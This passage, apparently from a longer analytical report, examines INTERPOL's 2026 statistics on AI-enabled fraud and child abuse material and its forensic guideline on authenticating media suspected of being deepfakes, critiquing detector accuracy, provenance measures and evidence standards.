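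When it announced that assessment, INTERPOL (2026) said that AI-enhanced fraud is "4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods". Help Net Security more cautiously reports this as something investigators believe. INTERPOL does not explain in the announcement whether the profit is per victim, per scheme or per day, or how frauds were classified as AI-enhanced. Even an accurate ratio would not prove that AI caused the difference, because large, well-organised groups may adopt new tools first and would probably earn more than small ones anyway.

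In June, INTERPOL (2026) reported that discussions about deepfakes rose by 600% between February and June 2024 on criminal forums and Telegram channels popular with Southeast Asian offenders. The figure is easy to misread because it measures only discussion, over a few months, and the data were two years old on publication. Criminals may discuss a tool because they use it, because somebody is advertising it or because it has been in the news. Antipov (2026), in *Дипфейки пошли в рост на 600%* ("Deepfakes up 600%"), reported the number correctly in the article but described it in the headline as a rise in deepfakes themselves.

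In August, INTERPOL (2026) announced that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes" in Africa, based on a survey of 36 member countries. The announcement's headline uses the weaker phrase "linked to". The difference matters because a fraudster who corrects an email's spelling with a chatbot has used AI but could have committed the fraud without it. INTERPOL also describes police readiness for AI in Africa as alarmingly low, so it is unclear how those forces could tell that AI was involved in more than half of their cases.

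The African share is almost 800 times the Philippine one, but neither number is much use for comparing regions. Criminals in the two places surely do not differ that much. The Philippine police counted cases registered as involving synthetic media, while the African figure covers all kinds of AI and probably depends heavily on officers' estimates.

### Counts of child abuse material

INTERPOL cites a firmer count for AI-generated CSAM from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds such material and works to have it removed. In 2025 the IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos that showed realistic child sexual abuse, and it placed 65% of the videos in Category A, its most severe class. Each unit in the count is one assessed image or video. The count is a minimum because it leaves out everything the IWF did not find, and it is a worldwide figure that cannot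 be divided by region.

It also cannot be compared with the roughly 5,000 reports in INTERPOL's 2024 paper to calculate a growth rate, because those went to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house, which counts reports, and a single report can contain many files.

In 2025 police from Singapore, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Malaysia and Thailand arrested 435 people in a joint operation against online child sexual exploitation. The offences included AI-generated child sexual abuse material, but INTERPOL does not say how many of the arrests involved it.

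### Public warnings and a common classification

In October 2026 INTERPOL (2026) launched a public campaign with three short AI-generated videos about deepfake scams. It said that public understanding was low and that criminals increasingly target private citizens, although people once saw deepfakes as a threat mainly to public figures. This is compatible with the study's ranking, in which impersonation of public figures comes first, because scammers impersonate public figures to take money from private citizens.

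If the campaign works, more victims will recognise a deepfake and report it. Police would then record more cases after the campaign than before it, even if criminals did nothing new.

INTERPOL groups the study's recommendations under training, guidelines and partnerships. It wants basic instruction for every officer, advanced courses for specialists, and lessons for judges and prosecutors on how investigators handle this evidence. It also wants written agreements with social media companies, because some remove most of what police ask them to, others remove only certain explicit content and a few remove nothing. It proposes expert groups drawn from police, industry and universities, and offers its secure network, I-24/7, for sensitive information. As in 2024, it sets no deadlines or budgets. The disclaimer describes the study's examples and discussions as options for consideration "rather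 than as recommendations".

INTERPOL's most important proposal for measurement is a common classification of AI crimes, though it does not supply one. The classification is meant to record offences the same way everywhere, so that police can count them, and to grade material by harm, so that police and companies know how quickly to act. A single scale would serve neither purpose well. The technical quality of a deepfake does not determine its harm, and even a crude one can cost someone their savings.

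Countries may not need new offences to count crimes involving AI. Police could keep recording cases as fraud or blackmail and add a field to the case record that states whether AI played a part, what it produced (a voice, a face, a document or text) and whether an examiner confirmed this or the victim only suspected it. The last item is essential because, without it, a force that trusts every victim's impression would report far more AI crime than one that waits for a forensic result. Police would also have to fill in the field when AI played no part, or nobody could calculate the percentage of cases that involved it.

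## The 2026 guideline: proving what is genuine

INTERPOL credits five outside specialists with the research and much of the writing for *False Facades*, the forensic guideline from Project SynthWave. Two are at Liverpool John Moores University, where one runs a master's course in audio and video forensics. The other three work for a company called Brytestar, the University of Glasgow and Ireland's police ombudsman. Four of the five belong to the Chartered Society of Forensic Sciences, whose *Interpol Publication of Global Guidelines* names them as co-authors.

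The 2026 guideline argues that police should focus less on catching fakes and more on establishing that media are genuine. Detection means looking for signs that a file is fake or altered, while authentication is a full forensic examination to establish whether the file is what it is said to be. Prosecutors need to show that a recording is genuine when a defendant dismisses real evidence as an AI fake, and a detector that finds nothing wrong doesn't prove this. Detectors also have to keep up with every new generator, but better fakes don't change the documented history of a genuine file.

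### Fakes made mostly of genuine material

A shallowfake is genuine media that someone has made misleading by ordinary editing, without AI. In 2019 somebody slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, and altered its pitch so that she seemed drunk. Such a video contains no AI-generated content for a deepfake detector to find. If the only deception is a false caption, even a full examination of the file may reveal nothing wrong, and investigators have to work out where and when the video was really made.

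A hybrid shallowfake is mostly genuine, with ordinary edits and a small AI-generated part. For example, a single word in a cloned voice can reverse the meaning of a real sentence. INTERPOL warns that tools built to recognise fully synthetic media may miss hybrids. It also reminds police that the genuine part of the file can still be important evidence.

The category is hard to apply to borderline cases. One of INTERPOL's examples is a shaky video stabilised with machine learning, but many modern cameras apply AI processing to everything they record. According to van Lierop and colleagues, this processing may leave traces that make ordinary pictures harder to distinguish from synthetic ones. INTERPOL's definition requires an intention to mislead, which an examiner cannot determine from the file.

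The guideline also introduces the "Leinster Principle", the idea that a fake is more convincing when it has the ordinary flaws of a real recording. The principle comes from a 2026 preprint that one of the guideline's writers co-authored.

### Two opposite mistakes

In 2021, Pennsylvania authorities charged Raffaela Spone with harassment, alleging that she had made deepfakes of her daughter's cheerleading rivals. The images and videos seemed to show the girls drinking, vaping and naked. The lead detective had judged them fake with the "naked eye". Nobody carried out a forensic analysis, and prosecutors later withdrew the deepfake claims. INTERPOL's guideline uses the case to warn that police can mistake genuine material for fake. Elsewhere, however, it cites the case as an example of synthetic media entering court proceedings, although nobody had shown that any of the material was synthetic.

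The opposite mistake happened at Pikesville High School in Baltimore. People believed that the voice in a recording of racist remarks was that of the principal, Eric Eiswert, and he was suspended. Forensic analysts, including a specialist under contract to the FBI, later concluded that AI had generated the recording and that a person had then edited it. INTERPOL dates the case to 2025, when Eiswert sued, but its source on the recording is from 2024.

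In both cases people relied on how the material looked or sounded. An examiner in Pennsylvania could have compared the original files with others from the same phones. In Pikesville, asking who made the recording, and on what device, might have raised doubts before the suspension.

### Following a file from its source

INTERPOL wants police to record a file's provenance before a laboratory examines the content. If a witness gives police a phone video of an assault, they first need a source statement, which records who filmed it, when, where and with what device. They can compare the statement with other evidence, such as security camera footage from the same street. But witnesses can lie or make mistakes, and there may be nobody to make a statement if the video has passed through several anonymous accounts.

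Police should also obtain the original file. INTERPOL warns against recording a video as it plays on a screen, because the copy loses metadata and picture quality that an examiner may need.

An examiner then extracts the metadata before anyone converts the file. A creation date after the assault, or a location in another town, would conflict with the witness's statement. The conflict may have an innocent cause, since a phone's clock can be wrong and copying can change a date. Matching metadata is not conclusive either, because people can forge it. The guideline's own link to its source on the Pikesville recording carries a similar trace, a tag that names ChatGPT as the place the link came from. Somebody probably found the page with ChatGPT, but the tag does not show whether they used it for anything else.

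Next, software calculates a hash, a short string of characters derived from all the data in the file. An identical copy has the same hash, but even a tiny change produces a different one. If the hash on the day of the trial matches the one from the day police received the video, the file has almost certainly not changed in between. A match does not show that the video was genuine when police received it, since a deepfake will also match if nobody changes the file afterwards. A different hash does not prove dishonest tampering, because converting the video to another format also changes the hash.

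The handling log, which forms the chain of custody, records who opened the file, when, why and with what tools. It usually begins when police receive the file, and it depends on people filling it in honestly. INTERPOL mentions that a blockchain, a shared database whose past entries are very hard to change, could protect the log. INTERPOL is right that blockchain "is not a magic fix" and has to be in use from the moment the file is created, since it would also preserve a false first entry.

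A digital watermark is an invisible marker in the picture or sound. A police body camera could add one as it records, and some AI programs mark what they generate. However, someone who learns how a watermark works may remove it from one file or insert it into another. INTERPOL therefore advises against relying on watermarks alone.

C2PA credentials are signed records of how a file was made and changed, written to a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera or editing program attaches the record to the file. Software can check the signature, and the check fails if someone later tampers with the file or the record. The record can state whether a photograph came from a camera, an editing program or an AI generator, but a valid signature cannot rule out a staged scene. Missing credentials prove little, because many devices never add them and apps can remove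 them. Van Lierop and colleagues left watermarking and similar precautions out of their review partly because forensic investigators usually arrive after the event, when it is too late to add them.

These measures work best for body cameras and other systems that police control from the start, and help much less with videos from social media. INTERPOL suggests that laboratories may exclude files whose provenance nobody can verify. That could benefit a guilty person when an anonymous video is the only record of a crime. It would be better to examine such files more closely and give them less weight.

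### AI flags, humans authenticate

INTERPOL divides forensic work on suspect files into two stages. In the first, identification, a suspicion can come from anyone, such as a witness, lawyer or officer, or from an AI tool. In the second, authentication, a human examiner tests the file and forms an opinion that can be presented in court. AI is more acceptable in the first stage because a flag there leads only to further examination. INTERPOL wants examiners to use AI results as evidence only if they can see which features produced the results and have the expertise to check those features by hand.

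A detector's flag alone is poor evidence. If 10 of 1,000 files are fake and a detector is right 90% of the time on both fake and genuine files, it will flag 9 of the fakes and 99 of the genuine files, so only 9 of its 108 flags, or about 8%, will be correct. The detector is still useful, because examiners can find nine of the ten fakes by studying 108 files instead of 1,000. If 500 of the files were fake, the same detector would flag 450 fakes and 50 genuine files, and 90% of its flags would be correct. To interpret a flag, an examiner therefore needs some idea of how common fakes are among the files.

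The detector also misses one fake. According to INTERPOL, most laboratories reserve authentication for files already identified as suspect, so nobody would examine this one. This practice is hard to reconcile with the guideline's main argument that police should confirm authenticity from the outset. A full examination of every file would cost too much, but police could take a source statement and a hash for each one.

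### How well people and software detect fakes

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 speakers. In one experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. The researchers did not tell them that some voices were clones. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener judged them to be the same person 83% of the time. For two real people with similar voices, the median was 11%.

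In the second experiment, 300people classified single clips as real or AI-generated. They correctly classified 61% of the clones and 67% of the genuine clips, so they mistook about a third of the genuine voices for AI, the same kind of mistake as in Pennsylvania. INTERPOL reports only the result for clones. The listeners were paid online participants, and the clips lasted about five seconds on average. The study by Barrington and colleagues is good evidence against trusting a quick impression, but it did not test examiners who have software, the original file and a known sample of the voice.

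INTERPOL's guideline warns of "impostor bias", the tendency of people who know about AI to doubt genuine media. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reports the opposite error, a consistent tendency among listeners to label cloned voices as human.

INTERPOL cites a meta-analysis of 56 papers by Diel and colleagues (2024). It puts people's average accuracy across all media at roughly 55%, barely better than guessing, and adds that training helped only a little. A later experiment, *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, found that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but did not make their answers more accurate. Accuracy also varies widely between tests. Barrington and colleagues mention studies in which people did no better than chance on portraits, and one on political speeches in which their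 accuracy was 80% or more.

Another result makes little sense as INTERPOL presents it. In a 2024 study of deepfake audio, people with and without forensic expertise supposedly identified deepfakes correctly a third of the time, mistook deepfakes for real recordings a third of the time and mistook real recordings for deepfakes a third of the time. If these are shares of all answers, nobody correctly identified a real recording.

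The broadest evidence on detection software is the *Interpol review* by van Lierop and colleagues, of the Netherlands Forensic Institute and the University of Amsterdam, which covers more than 400 studies. Despite its title, it is not part of Project SynthWave. INTERPOL hosts a meeting of forensic laboratory managers every three years, for which specialists review recent research in their fields. Butler's *INTERPOL Review of Forensic Biology and DNA, 2023-2025* describes itself as part of the November 2025 meeting, and the deepfake review appears to belong to the same series. One of the deepfake review's four authors, Zeno Geradts, sat on the meeting's organising committee, according to INTERPOL's *Forensic Symposium*. Independent scientists wrote the review, and it does not state INTERPOL's policy.

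Van Lierop and colleagues searched for papers published between January 2022 and June 2025 and selected them by relevance, citations, and the standing of the journal or conference. They found that the best detectors were almost perfect on images from generators in their training data, but accuracy ranged from 70% to 100% on images from other generators. Police seldom know which generator made a file, so they almost always face the second situation.

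That range cannot be used to predict how a detector would perform on police files. Only about a fifth of the studies tested detection after compression, blurring or similar changes, and the test images were generally of higher quality than much forensic evidence. About 98% of the detection papers dealt with images and only 2% with video. The review also concentrates on fully generated pictures and video, so its figures do not apply to hybrids or audio.

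### A stricter test for AI than for older methods

INTERPOL wants police to ask seven questions before they adopt a detection tool. Has anyone other than the developer tested it? Does it work on poor-quality or manipulated files? Can someone explain its results? Are the results consistent? Does the tool fit into the chain of custody? Does anyone update and retest it? Who is accountable for keeping "snake oil" out? These are good questions, but INTERPOL does not apply them to the older methods it recommends.

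It is also inconsistent about those methods. In the introduction, INTERPOL calls frame analysis, spectral audio fingerprinting and metadata inspection "no longer adequate" against AI. The executive summary describes frame analysis and spectral fingerprinting as overlooked, and the detection chapter lists ten groups of techniques for images and video and 26 techniques for audio. It gives no error rate for any of them.

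Some methods have a solid physical basis. Mains electricity alternates at about 50 or 60 cycles a second, but the frequency constantly drifts a little. Recordings can pick up the hum, so an examiner can compare its drift with a database of the grid's past frequencies to date the recording. A sudden jump in the hum may mean that someone cut the recording.

Other techniques are much weaker. INTERPOL lists cross-fades, in which one sound fades out as the next fades in, as a possible sign of synthetic speech. It adds that sound editors use them routinely and that their absence may also indicate a fake. An examiner can learn nothing from cross-fades until somebody measures how often they occur in real and fake recordings.

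INTERPOL requires forensic methods to be measurable, repeatable and peer-reviewed, and it tells examiners not to rely on a single technique. But using more techniques raises the risk of flagging a genuine recording as fake. If 26 independent tests each gave a false alarm on 5% of genuine recordings, about 74% of genuine recordings would fail at least one.

The guideline also overstates the weaknesses of AI detectors. INTERPOL writes that they offer almost no explanation of their results. Van Lierop and colleagues agree that this is a problem for many of the best ones, but they describe others that combine understandable features with a simple classifier and are easy to explain. INTERPOL also links a lack of transparency with a lack of repeatability, but a fixed version of a program can give the same answer for the same file every time, even if nobody can explain that answer.

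Researchers can also run a detector on thousands of files known to be real or fake and count its mistakes. Testing human examiners this way would take far longer. According to INTERPOL's *Innovation Snapshots* (2026), the British testing framework does this with scenarios based on reported crimes such as fraud and impersonation. A detector that did well in such tests would have better evidence behind it than the guideline gives for most of its 26 audio techniques.

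### The comparison with DNA

To show what AI detectors lack, INTERPOL compares them with DNA analysis, in which it says a match needs at least "95 per cent confidence" to be defensible in court. Laboratories normally report DNA evidence as a likelihood ratio rather than as a percentage confidence. The ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the DNA came from the suspect than if it came from an unrelated person. For a full profile, it can be in the billions.

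Searches of DNA databases use thresholds for the likelihood ratio or for the number of matching locations in the DNA. *Advances and Challenges in Forensic Genetics* describes a proposal to adjust the threshold to the size of the database and the risk of false matches that police will accept. A general 95% rule would be unworkable for these searches, because if one unrelated person in 20 matched, a search of a million profiles would produce about 50,000 false matches. INTERPOL lists ISO 21043 among the standards laboratories should consider. According to *Best practice for forensic anthropology reporting*, that standard sets out the likelihood-ratio approach.

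An AI detector can report its results in the same way. In the example of 1,000 files, the detector flags 90% of fakes and 10% of genuine files, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 9. Van Lierop and colleagues recommend this because it is unclear what a score of "70% synthetic" means, and they say developers can adapt their models fairly easily. DNA evidence is also probabilistic, though INTERPOL dismisses a detector's score as "a probabilistic guess". DNA evidence is more convincing because its likelihood ratios are much larger and scientists have tested the method far more thoroughly.

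### Recommendations and later work

INTERPOL closes the guideline with eleven recommendations for the short, medium and long term, without dates. In the short term, it wants officers to learn how AI works and technology companies to share responsibility for detection. Laboratories should strengthen their audio work, which has lagged behind their work on pictures, and examiners should master genuine media before they study fakes. This last recommendation is especially useful because someone who does not know what a normal phone recording looks like cannot recognise an abnormal one. Later steps include regular retraining, tests of detectors on realistic material, joint research and laws that define the misuse of deepfakes. None of the eleven mentions provenance or the chain of custody, so the list omits the guideline's main argument.

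In the long term, INTERPOL wants researchers to share sensitive detection methods with police and restrict their publication when the risks outweigh the benefits. The worry that criminals will learn from published research is reasonable, but the proposal conflicts with the guideline's own demand for peer review and independent validation. A defendant also cannot properly challenge a secret method. Laboratories could publish error rates and keep some details confidential, provided that courts let defence experts inspect the method.

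The guideline also needs editing. The footnotes for three of the ISO standards it lists name different standards, and according to its disclaimer, nobody has formally edited the text. These flaws matter more as forensic science moves from advisory best practice to formal standards, which *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* describes as a key trend.

INTERPOL calls the guideline a living document that will need regular revision. Its description of Project SynthWave PLUS, which runs from March 2026 to February 2027, does not mention a new edition, though the project would be an obvious place to produce one. Japan is again funding the work, which involves the same nine Southeast Asian countries. INTERPOL plans research, training, a network of experts and a forum for police, companies and universities.

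INTERPOL's General Assembly, where member countries vote on its policies, ended a four-day meeting in Hong Kong on 3 December 2026. INTERPOL (2026) lists AI-enabled cybercrime and terrorism among the subjects of the key resolutions. AI's effect on crime was among the topics that attracted most attention, according to Legal Daily's *通过多项决议加强合作应对人工智能衍生犯罪* (2026) ("Resolutions strengthen cooperation against AI-related crime"). The press release in LiveNews.co.nz's *INTERPOL General Assembly wraps up in Hong Kong* (2026) also lists the main resolutions but does not mention deepfakes or the authentication of evidence.
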